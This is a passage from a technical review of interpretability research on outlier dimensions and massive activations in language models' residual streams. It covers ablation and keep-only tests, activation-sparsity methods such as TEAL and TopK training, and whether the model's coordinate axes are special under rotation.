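The account works for five of the eight models. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the token they favour most add up to almost nothing. With only its four outliers left, OPT-13B ranked "I" first for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments. "I" must have led by very little, because the median surprisal was 10.5, close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess. Gemma-9B is similar. The researchers suggest that outliers in these two models might serve a different function, perhaps closer to that of massive activations (extreme values at a few token positions, mostly in middle layers).

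Keeping only the outliers in StableLM-12B gives a median surprisal of 27.8, far worse than the 11.5 of a uniform guess, so the outliers must strongly raise the probability of wrong tokens. Removing them lowers accuracy by 19 points, the largest loss in the table. It also reduces the number of different predicted tokens from 8,029 to 1,821, whereas that number rises in the other models. The outliers and the other dimensions may normally offset each other in StableLM-12B, so that either group alone gives poor predictions, but Macocco and colleagues leave the question open.

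### Where the outliers come from

Most of the final layer's outlier dimensions aren't outliers in earlier layers, so the model must create them near the end. To find the source, the researchers split the matrix that the last MLP uses to write to the residual stream into its main output directions, and marked the coordinates that stand out in each. In Pythia-12B, 43 coordinates stand out in the second direction, and 25 of them are among the 36 outlier dimensions, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. The final normalisation's weights and biases also enlarge the outliers in most models, though in Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B the increase seems to come from the MLP alone.

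Saved versions of Pythia-12B show when this happens in training.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500 the model already overpredicts "the", "that" and "and" without outliers contributing. It has 38 outliers by step 4,000, but removing them lowers performance by only 0.4 points, and most of them are no longer outliers at the end of training. So a coordinate can be extreme long before the model depends on it. The model's dependence on outliers grows over the rest of training, while the set of outliers keeps changing.

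### Earlier experiments

Researchers had noticed extreme coordinates years earlier and disagreed about whether they matter. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied mainly BERT and its relatives, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They disabled a coordinate by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in the output LayerNorm of every layer. Disabling one coordinate of RoBERTa, a BERT variant, changed 24 parameters and raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Disabling both of the model's outlier coordinates raised the loss to 7.85, while disabling two random coordinates gave a loss of 2.00.

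The same researchers found that BERT can work without its outliers if it is trained further after they are disabled. Disabling both outliers after fine-tuning (extra training on a specific task) lowered BERT's score by 28 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by 1.4 points. A removal test therefore measures what a finished model depends on, and a model with slightly different training may not need the same coordinates.

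Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that coordinates with large values can have little effect on predictions. They found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the rest average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The researchers zeroed one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers and used KL divergence to measure how much 10,000 predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. In BERT, there was less mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions.

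These results can be reconciled because a coordinate can be huge and still add about the same amount to every token's logit. This mismatch between size and effect also occurs in OPT-13B, a much larger model. In addition, Timkey and van Schijndel tested single coordinates at one layer, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues removed theirs from all layers at once, so the damage could accumulate across layers.

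Much larger models also depend on their outliers, as Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues found in *LLM.int8()* (2022). They wanted to store models with 8-bit numbers, but a few extreme values left too little precision for the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, each sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those six to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for six random coordinates. It also lowered the probability that attention gives to its top position by more than 20%, so much of the damage probably occurs well before the readout.

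### The opposite result in BERT

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiments and also found that removing the outliers harmed the model. Accuracy on the same sentence test fell from 84.5% to 58.4% when they removed the two outliers, but stayed at 84.5% when they removed two random coordinates. When they had BERT fill in hidden words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, it predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues found the reverse in their models, and suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

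The layer at which the coordinates are removed seems at least as important. Puccetti and colleagues disabled them in every layer. In BERT's middle layers, the size of the outlier values rises with the frequency of the input token, not the token being predicted. Removing the outliers also erased a pattern in which many attention heads attend to punctuation and special tokens. One of the two outliers, coordinate 381, did the most damage when disabled in layers 4 to 6 of 12. A model whose attention is disrupted halfway through may be unable to use the context, which would leave common words as its best guess. Removing a bonus for common words at the last step should instead make the model predict them less often. Disabling BERT's outliers only at the final layer and counting common words again would test this explanation.

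### Newer models

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also finds persistent outliers, which it calls "residual sinks", in GPT-OSS, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI that has no massive activations. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) examines only attention weights. In Llama-2, coordinate 1512 stands out in the weights that write to the residual stream in all 32 layers. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 does so in all 12 layers. It is also one of the two outliers whose removal did so much damage in the earlier experiments. Two unrelated methods therefore identify coordinate 588, though large weights don't show that a prediction depends on it.

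The effect of removing one coordinate varies a lot between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy dropped only slightly. Removing the largest channel from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that produces text by repeatedly filling in masked positions, made it repeat the same tokens whatever the prompt. LLaDA's channel is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier at every position, and the paper compares it to a learned constant bias.

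In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, Qiu argues instead that outliers work through the normalisation layers. A large coordinate raises σ, which shrinks all the others. At the final layer of a model with RMSNorm, this rescaling can't change the top token, so it can't explain the accuracy that Llama-3-8B loses. But zeroing coordinates after the normalisation can't detect rescaling, and outliers may well both rescale the other coordinates and affect the prediction directly. Zeroing them before the normalisation, once with σ frozen and once with σ recomputed, would separate the two effects.

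None of these newer studies repeated the paired removal and keep-only tests, so the frequent-token account is still based mainly on eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of which don't fit it.

### Needed for some predictions, enough for almost none

Six of the eight models depend on a fixed set of 12 to 38 outlier coordinates for a substantial share of their correct predictions. Without these coordinates, the net loss of correct predictions ranges from 10% in Mistral-7B to 39% in StableLM-12B. Most correct predictions probably remain correct, and in the five models that fit the frequent-token account, the lost ones are probably disproportionately common words. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers are hardly needed.

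The same sets are far from sufficient. The best keep-only result is 7.4%, in OLMo2-13B, which is about the share of correct tokens that are "the" or "a". The outliers do not determine the next token by themselves. They provide an initial bias toward some tokens, which thousands of other coordinates must override when the context requires a different one.

This affects how to interpret the figure of 11 to 90 coordinates per prediction. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the logits of the tokens they most promote as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Many of these outliers will be among the largest contributors to the raw logit of "the" in sentence after sentence. The lists of largest contributors would be short and would overlap heavily, but mostly because "the" is a common word. Repeating the count without the outliers, and for the logit difference between "the"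 and a similarly frequent token, would remove most of this effect.

A different fixed set could still do better. Macocco and colleagues chose their coordinates by size, and they note that many dimensions with ordinary values also correlate strongly with token frequency. Token frequency may not belong to particular coordinates. The forum post *llms universally learn a feature representing token* treats it as a single learned direction, and tries to influence GPT-2 Small by adding multiples of that direction to the final vector. The failure of 12 outliers also doesn't imply that 500 coordinates, ranked by their contributions to logit differences on separate documents, would fail. The keep-only curve for such a ranking would show how large a shared set must be to preserve most predictions.

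## Testing coordinates in earlier layers

At the final layer, we can run the model once, store the vector, and do each ablation as arithmetic on it. If we instead change the vector after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, we have to run the remaining 22 layers on the altered vector for each ablation. The result is also harder to interpret. A large effect can mean that the coordinates carry information about the next token, or only that the ablation broke the model. If the effect is small, the coordinates may be unimportant, or later layers may have compensated for the loss.

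### What happens after the change

Every later attention and MLP sublayer normalises the altered vector again and responds to it non-linearly, so the effects of removing coordinates are no longer additive. Removing two coordinates together can do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

Attention also spreads the change between positions. In "She poured the milk into the", the model predicts the next token at the last "the", but a layer-10 coordinate at "milk" can still affect that prediction. A claim about an earlier layer therefore needs to specify which positions it covers. Fifty coordinates at every position in a 1,000-token text amount to 50,000 numbers.

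An ablated coordinate does not stay at zero, because later layers keep adding to it. Zeroing it after layer 10 removes only what the embedding and the first ten layers added. Researchers can zero it again after every layer, but then the damage accumulates, as it may have in the BERT experiments of Kovaleva and colleagues.

### Direct and total effect

Let h be the vector after layer 10 at the last position, δ the change that the ablation makes to it, and f_m the output that a later part m adds. The ablation also changes each of those outputs, by Δ_m. The final vector goes from

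$$h + \sum_m f_m \quad\text{to}\quad h + \delta + \sum_m (f_m + \Delta_m)$$

The direct effect is the change in the prediction due to δ alone, with all later outputs held at their original values. The total effect includes the Δ_m as well. If we freeze the final σ and write v for the vector with entries γ_i(W_{t,i} − W_{r,i})/σ, the lead of token t over its rival r changes by

$$\text{total effect} = v\cdot\delta + \sum_m v\cdot\Delta_m$$

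so we can separate the two as follows:

1. Run the intact model. Save the final vector, its σ and the output of every later part, and record the top token's lead over the runner-up.
2. Choose the layer, the positions and the replacement values, and compute δ. The direct effect is v·δ at the last position. If the ablation changes only earlier positions, it is zero.
3. Run the later layers on the altered vectors, save their outputs again and subtract the original outputs to get each Δ_m.
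4. Check that the terms add up to the total effect with σ frozen. Then recompute σ and report the difference separately.
5. Repeat all of this for the control sets, at the same layer and positions.

Suppose "cup" leads "glass" by 4 logits. The same direct effect can go with very different totals.

| What the later layers do | Direct effect | Change through later layers | Total effect | Remaining lead |
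|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Make up for part of the loss | −2 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Depend on the removed values | −2 | −5 | −7 | −3 |
| Depend on values with no direct contribution | 0 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

In the last row, the coordinates contribute nothing directly to the lead, yet removing them makes "glass" win.

### Self-repair

Researchers call the compensation in the second row self-repair. It offsets 70% of the loss, about as much as the backup attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers removed one attention layer at a time, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that forces a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching some off during training.

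Erasure can look like self-repair even when no head acts as a backup. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the lead of "cup" and a later head removes 1.5 of it, like the erasing heads that Janiak et al. found. If we remove the early head's output, the direct effect is −2. But the later head now has nothing to erase, which gives back 1.5, so the total effect is only −0.5. Three quarters of the loss seems to have been repaired, although the early output never added more than 0.5 on balance. We can use the saved outputs to tell the two cases apart, because an erasing head already wrote against "cup" in the intact run, while a backup head starts to write in favour of "cup" only after the ablation.

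While self-repair can hide a set's importance in a removal test, a keep-only test at layer 10 is more likely to overstate the importance of the coordinates outside the set. It replaces almost the entire vector, and the later layers may fail simply because they never received a similar vector in training. Using means or values from another prompt as replacements reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A failed keep-only test is therefore weaker evidence at layer 10 than at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the readout remain.

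### Massive activations

Ablating massive activations is the clearest example of breaking a model without removing information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines them as values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

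Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at most positions. Using Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier dimensions, Sun and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were coordinates with massive activations.

The researchers then changed the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue. They set each activation either to zero or to its mean over 100 texts.

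| | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-13B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values made no difference. LLaMA2-7B therefore breaks when at most four particular values are zeroed, but replacing them with constants does no harm. A value that is the same on every input can't carry information about which word comes next, and the experiment with means shows that any small variation in these values is unimportant too.

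Zero is also far outside the normal range. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so setting it to zero moves it by 18 standard deviations. In LLaMA2-13B, the distance is about 87 standard deviations.

### How a constant can be indispensable

Massive activations usually occur at the first token, while the model makes its prediction at the last. They therefore have no direct effect on that prediction, so all the damage from ablating them must come through attention. Sun and colleagues found that after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them, a pattern known as an attention sink.

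Suppose a head gives the first of 100 tokens a score of 1 and each of the others a score of −5. The softmax assigns 80% of the attention to the first token and 20% to the other 99 combined. If removing the massive activation lowers the first token's score to −5, the other 99 tokens receive 99% of the attention. The head then adds about five times as much information from those tokens, and the same happens in many heads across many layers.

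The normalisation makes this worse. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, values of 2,557 and −1,507 alone raise σ to about 46. If the other coordinates have a root mean square of about 0.5, the normalisation shrinks them to about 0.01, so the next attention part receives almost no information about the first word itself. Zeroing the two large values makes all the others about 90 times larger after normalisation, so the attention part receives the content of an arbitrary word instead of an almost constant signal.

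### Where massive activations come from

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump to one layer in each model examined, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's MLP amplifies the first token's vector far more than the others, mainly in coordinates with large γ, and the MLP then enlarges it further. After that, the vector has nearly the same length and direction across layers and inputs. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so this nearly constant vector can't simply be the embedding of one.

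Shi and colleagues also weakened the effect by masking some of the coordinates with large γ at the input to attention. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a harder science test. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model doesn't need the constant at full strength.

Late layers cancel the large values that early layers produce. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports measurements of this in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an early MLP produces −300.5 in coordinate 788 at the first token, and the last layer adds +299.75 to it. Coordinate 788 can therefore be essential in the middle of the model even though its value is unremarkable at the readout. Ablating it halfway through might even create a large value at the end, if the last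 layer still adds its 300.

Raman and colleagues also tried to remove massive activations in two places. Replacing them in the MLP's output raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on WikiText from 6.9 to more than 21,000. Replacing the extreme values one step earlier, in the MLP's hidden neurons, raised it only to 7.0 or 7.1 and, according to the paper, prevented massive activations from forming. These results are hard to reconcile, because the MLP's output is a linear function of those neurons and both interventions should remove the same large values. The first result agrees with Sun and colleagues' zeroing experiment. Where Raman and colleagues used a "mean" as the replacement, it was the mean of all the values in the tensor, which is close to zero, and not the usual value of the massive activation. The second result would need to be replicated independently before anyone concludes that models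 can work without massive activations.

### A protected output channel

Massive activations may exist only because the residual stream serves two purposes. It holds intermediate results and is also the vector from which the model computes its prediction, so the model may need to reserve a few stable coordinates. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this hypothesis by training models with two streams. Layers can write to and erase from the first stream but can only add to the second, and by the end of training the unembedding uses only the second. If the hypothesis were right, the second stream should have no massive activations.

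The protected stream did have an extreme coordinate, at both 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, that coordinate's average size was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary transformer with about the same loss. But its values at the first token were 3.4 times as large as its average over all tokens, while in the ordinary model the two were about equal. Vemula then increased the penalty for additions to the protected stream. The coordinate became the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%, and the first-token ratio rose from 3.4 to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the extreme coordinate probably has a function, since the model rebuilds it in whichever stream its output is computed from.

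Copying seems at least as likely an explanation. The protected stream receives its content from the workspace through a learned map that is initialised as the identity, and coordinate 22 is the dominant one in both streams. A coordinate that is extreme in the workspace would carry over to the protected stream without the model rebuilding it. A ratio of 7, or even 28, is also far below the factor of 1,000 in the usual definition of massive activations. In another configuration, normalising the queries and keys in attention reduced the ratio to 6.8 and almost removed the concentration at the first token, again at about the same loss. Vemula did not ablate the coordinate in the protected stream, trained each configuration only once and acknowledges that massive activations are most extreme in much larger models.

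### Coordinates that change with the wording

Massive activations show that we can't judge a set of coordinates by zeroing it without suitable controls. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, used controls when testing nine models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters. They took pairs of sentences from a collection of paraphrases and ranked a layer's coordinates by how much they differed, on average, between the two sentences. Then they zeroed the highest-ranked coordinates, let the model continue and measured the length of the change in its output.

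In four models, the researchers zeroed 64 coordinates at the middle layer over 1,000 sentences and measured the change in the logits at the last position. In the other five, they zeroed 20 coordinates at three depths over 100 sentences. For these models they measured the change in the final hidden vector, averaged over positions, and reported the depth with the largest ratio. As controls, they chose the same number of coordinates from outside the top and bottom of the ranking, taking those whose individual variability was closest to the top set's average.

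| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Effect relative to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 64 | 18.2 times |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 18.2 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 5.6 times |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 26.5 times |
| Phi-2 | 20 | 14.5 times |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 19.7 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20 | 5.8 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20 | 9.2 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 9.2 times |

In the 7- to 13-billion-parameter models, these sets make up between 0.4% and 1.6% of the coordinates. When Grant and Wang applied the 20-coordinate test to all nine models, the ratio was highest a quarter of the way through the network in seven models and halfway through in the other two.

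The authors point out that the controls are not fully matched. Their total variability is 0.13 to 0.53 times that of the top set, so part of the ratio reflects how much variability the ablation removes. If damage grew in proportion to total variability, this difference alone would produce ratios of about 2 to 8. That could account for the ratios in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but not in Llama-2-13B.

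Massive activations may account for some of the rest. The paper's standard procedure averages each sentence's vectors over all positions. If the ranking also uses these averages, a constant value at the first token will look variable whenever two paraphrases differ in length. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 at the first token adds 128 to the average of a 20-token sentence and 102 to that of a 25-token sentence. The difference of 26 is over a hundred times a typical activation. Coordinates 1415 and 2533 would then be near the top of the ranking, and zeroing them would do great damage for reasons unrelated to paraphrases. Repeating the test with means instead of zeros, and leaving the first token untouched, would show how much of the effect remains.

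The length of the change in the logits also doesn't measure the change in the prediction, because it includes any shift that all the logits share, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities.

A second experiment avoided that problem by measuring KL divergence. It removed the 20 directions that vary most between paraphrases, which need not be coordinate axes. In the typical layer, this changed the next-token probabilities between 18 and 398 times as much as removing 20 random directions, depending on the model. These random directions were not matched in size. A third experiment used matched ones and measured whether the model could still complete factual statements. Mistral-7B named the right answer in 46.7% of cases when intact, in none without the 20 directions, and in 47.0% without the matched random ones. Llama-2-7B fell from 47.3% to 4.7% without the 20 directions, but scored 48.7%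 without the matched random ones. The later layers evidently could not compensate for the loss. A small part of the stream can therefore be necessary at an earlier layer, but none of these experiments kept only that part, so they do not show whether it is enough.

### Dropping the small values at every layer

The closest thing to a keep-only test at earlier layers comes from research on making models run faster. If an entry of a vector is zero, the computer doesn't need to load the weights that would multiply it. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, which sets every entry below a threshold to zero at the input of each of the seven weight matrices in a layer. TEAL's thresholds are estimated in advance from ordinary text. The entries set to zero differ from token to token, so TEAL tests whether each token needs only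 some coordinates, not whether a fixed set is enough for all tokens.

Five of the seven matrices take the normalised residual vector as input, and TEAL ignores that vector's small coordinates when applying them. The other two take intermediate results, which have their own coordinates. The residual stream still carries the full vector to the next layer, which may use a coordinate that the previous layer ignored.

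The table shows perplexity on WikiText. Lower is better, and comparisons make sense only within a column.

| Entries set to zero | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 2.93 | 5.07 | 3.12 | 4.92 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 3.02 | 5.09 | 3.13 | 5.01 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 3.52 | 5.22 | 3.25 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 3.50 | 5.31 |
| 65% | 9.06 | 6.29 | 6.62 | 4.28 | 6.23 |

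Zeroing a quarter of the entries barely raises perplexity. Zeroing half raises it by 7% in Llama-2-7B, 14% in Llama-3-8B and 47% in Llama-3-70B. Zeroing 65% raises it by 27% in Mistral-7B and more than doubles it in Llama-3-70B.

The figures make TEAL look slightly better than it is because Liu and colleagues did not apply it to the early part of each text in this test. They found that most of the damage from applying it to a prompt comes from the first tokens, and they suspect attention sinks are the cause. *La RoSA* (2025), which presents a competing method, applied TEAL to every token and got slightly worse results than the original paper.

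A model with no sparsity in its coordinates would probably also tolerate losing the smaller half of the entries, then perform increasingly badly as more were removed. Liu and colleagues observe that the inputs to attention and to the MLP have roughly Gaussian values. In a dense Gaussian vector, the smaller half of the entries holds only 7% of the squared length, the smallest 65% hold 17%, and the smallest 99% hold 92%.

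### Better ways to choose what to drop

A small entry can still matter if the weights that multiply it are large. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) describes two methods that account for this. WINA ranks each entry by its size multiplied by the norm of its weights. R-Sparse multiplies the largest entries by the full weights and the rest by a simplified version of the weight matrix, instead of discarding them.

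*RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) combines a weighted ranking with a rotation of the residual stream and a shift in the values of the MLP's hidden neurons. The shift addresses the problem with using zero as a replacement value, since many of these neurons have values that cluster around a different constant. RoShift subtracts each neuron's median, drops the values that are now close to zero and restores the effect of the medians at the end of the MLP, so a dropped neuron in effect takes its median value instead of zero. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher than TEAL's with half of the entries dropped and 3.3 points higher with 60% dropped.

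Song and colleagues also measured the error in Llama-3.1-8B when they dropped half the coordinates without the rotation, at the inputs to attention and to one of the MLP's matrices. The dropped coordinates held 4.4% of the squared activations, weighted by the size of the weights. Removing them caused an average squared error of 2.1% in the matrices' outputs. The 4.4% is a little below the 7% for a Gaussian vector, but ranking coordinates with the weights taken into account would lower the share in a dense model too.

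### Models trained to use few values

All these methods work on models that learned to use their whole vector. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) instead trained small Llama-style models in which every layer except the last two keeps only the 64 largest hidden values at each position and sets the rest to zero. They phased this in over the first fifth of training. These layers keep 6.3% of their values in models of width 1,024 and 3.1% in models of width 2,048. The table compares the 24-layer models with ordinary ones trained on the same data.

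| | 1,024 wide, dense | 1,024 wide, top 64 | 2,048 wide, dense | 2,048 wide, top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.3% | 30.5% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 32.1% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 48.9% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |

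In the narrower model, the restriction cuts accuracy on ARC-Easy by almost half, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. This result contradicts the paper's description of the drops on the science questions as small and its conclusion that the restriction "does not materially degrade" performance. Accuracy on WinoGrande hardly changes, but all four models score close to the 50% chance level, so it could not fall much further.

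Perplexity gives a better idea of how much sparsity worsens predictions. The sparse model with a width of 2,048 does about as well on held-out text as the dense model with half that width. The sparse model with a width of 1,024 and 24 layers has a perplexity of 14.96, slightly worse than the 14.67 of a dense model with only 8 layers.

Takahashi and colleagues also varied the number of active values in the 8-layer model. Perplexity was 16.13 with 64 of 1,024 values and 18.75 with 8. A transformer can therefore learn to predict text reasonably well while most of its layers pass on less than 1% of their values. This is possible partly because the choice of active coordinates carries information in addition to their values, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 coordinates out of 1,024. The last two layers seem to need more active values. When the researchers made these layers sparse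 as well, with 64 values, perplexity rose from 16.13 to 19.40 on held-out text, although it fell on WikiText.

### Half, or one percent?

The table below gives the shares kept at each position in the experiments above, for comparison with the published claim of 0.3% to 2.2%.

| Model | Share kept | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with TEAL | 50% | 5.87 | 6.67 |
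| Llama-3-8B with TEAL | 35% | 5.87 | 9.06 |
| TopK model, 2,048 wide, 24 layers | 3.1%, last two layers dense | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| TopK model, 1,024 wide, 8 layers | 0.8%, last two layers dense | 14.67 | 18.75 |

Keeping about 1% of the entries works only in models trained with that level of sparsity. In an ordinary model, performance already drops substantially when a third of the entries remain. If each layer of Llama-3-8B used only about forty coordinates per token, and these were the large ones, TEAL should be able to discard 99% of the entries with little loss in performance.

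This comparison is not quite a fair test of the claim, though. TEAL drops entries at all 224 weight matrices of a 32-layer model at once, so small errors accumulate. A single layer could probably lose more than half of its coordinates before the prediction changed. TEAL also keeps the largest entries, which need not be the ones that favour "cup" over "glass". And perplexity depends on the probability of every token in a text, while the claim is about the coordinates that support one logit. Forty coordinates at one layer might be enough to keep "cup" as the top prediction, even though no layer can function normally with only forty.

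## Whether the model's own coordinate axes are special

The counts and ablations so far all use the coordinates in which the model stores its residual-stream vector. But a rotated copy of the model would have different coordinates and the same outputs. A prediction that seems to depend on 50 native coordinates might also seem to depend on about 50 coordinates along randomly chosen axes, in which case the native axes would not be special.

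### Rotating the whole model

Take a model with RMSNorm and let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by R. Each addition to the stream then arrives rotated, and their sum is Rh instead of h. Next, replace every matrix A that reads from the stream with ARᵀ. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so σ stays the same, and each reading matrix produces

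$$(A R^{\top})\,\frac{R h}{\sigma} = \frac{A h}{\sigma}$$

as it did before the rotation. Every attention and MLP part therefore computes the same thing as before. At the last step, where A is the unembedding, the logits are also the same.

We have to fold γ into the reading matrices first, because after a rotation RMSNorm would apply it along different directions.

LayerNorm needs two more changes because it also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant β. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the direction whose entries are all equal, and most rotations move that direction. We can change the embeddings and the writing matrices so that every addition to the stream already has a mean of zero. The subtraction then does nothing, so we can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. We can absorb β into the bias of the next matrix.

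Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that we can multiply the unembedding's input vector by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and the unembedding by that matrix's inverse, without changing any token's probability. Rescaling individual coordinates this way also preserves each one's contribution to the logits, but a rotation generally changes these contributions.

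### The same logit with one coordinate or four

Suppose the final vector is (3, 0, 0, 0) and the unembedding row for "cup", with γ already folded in, is (2, 1, 0, −1). We rotate both with

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The root mean square σ is 1.5 before and after.

| | Native axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
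| Final vector | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Normalised vector | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Row for "cup" | (2, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |
| Contributions | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |
| Logit | 4 | 4 |
| Participation ratio of the vector | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio of the contributions | 1 | 2 |

A coordinate count therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as the function the model computes. Two models could give identical outputs on every input even though one uses a single coordinate and the other uses four. The count can still reveal something about how training arranged the weights, but only if the model's own axes give a different result from other axes.

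### The rotation test

1. Fold γ into the unembedding. Let u be the normalised final vector without γ, and let w be the top token's unembedding row minus its rival's.
2. Calculate the native contributions uᵢwᵢ and summarise them by a rule fixed in advance, such as the participation ratio.
3. Draw a random rotation and multiply both u and w by it. Check that the new contributions add up to the same logit difference.
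4. Apply the same rule to the new contributions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a thousand rotations and find the share of counts that are at least as low as the native one.

If hardly any rotation gives a count as low as the native axes do, the native axes concentrate the contributions more than arbitrary axes do. For a claim about the whole model, we can apply each rotation to several hundred prompts and compare the average counts. These averages vary little between rotations, so the native axes' average may be lower than all thousand rotated averages even if the difference is trivial. We therefore also need to consider how large the difference is.

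We can predict roughly what the rotations will give. A random rotation preserves only the lengths of u and w and the angle between them, and with thousands of coordinates, the rotated entries behave like pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers. If ρ is the cosine of the angle, the participation ratio is about

$$d\,\frac{(1+2\rho^2)^2}{9+72\rho^2+24\rho^4}$$

With 4,096 coordinates and a small ρ, this is about 450, compared with about 1,365 for the random readout model on its native axes. Rotating that model would make it look three times as sparse. So a participation ratio of 450 on the native axes is not evidence that those axes are special, even though it is only 11% of the vector's width.

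To make the same comparison for ablations, we select the top k rotated coordinates by the same rule for each rotation and repeat the removal and keep-only tests. In the random readout model, a few well-chosen coordinates can make almost any token the top prediction, so they will probably do well in these tests along random axes too.

### Rotating only one side

Rotating a direction but not the activations is a misleading test, because the rotated direction will usually look unimportant. If a researcher finds that the first coordinate matters and rotates its axis to (½, ½, ½, ½), the vector (3, 0, 0, 0) has a component of only 1.5 along the new direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length.

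However, the same would happen to any important direction, including one that mixes all 4,096 coordinates equally. The shortcut compares an important direction with a random one, which is a reasonable way to test whether the direction matters but can't show whether the coordinate axes are special.

Rotating the activations but not the unembedding is worse because it changes the model. In the example, the rotated vector (1, 1, 1, 1) and the original unembedding row (2, 1, 0, −1) give a logit of 2 instead of 4.

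### Anthropic's search for the cause

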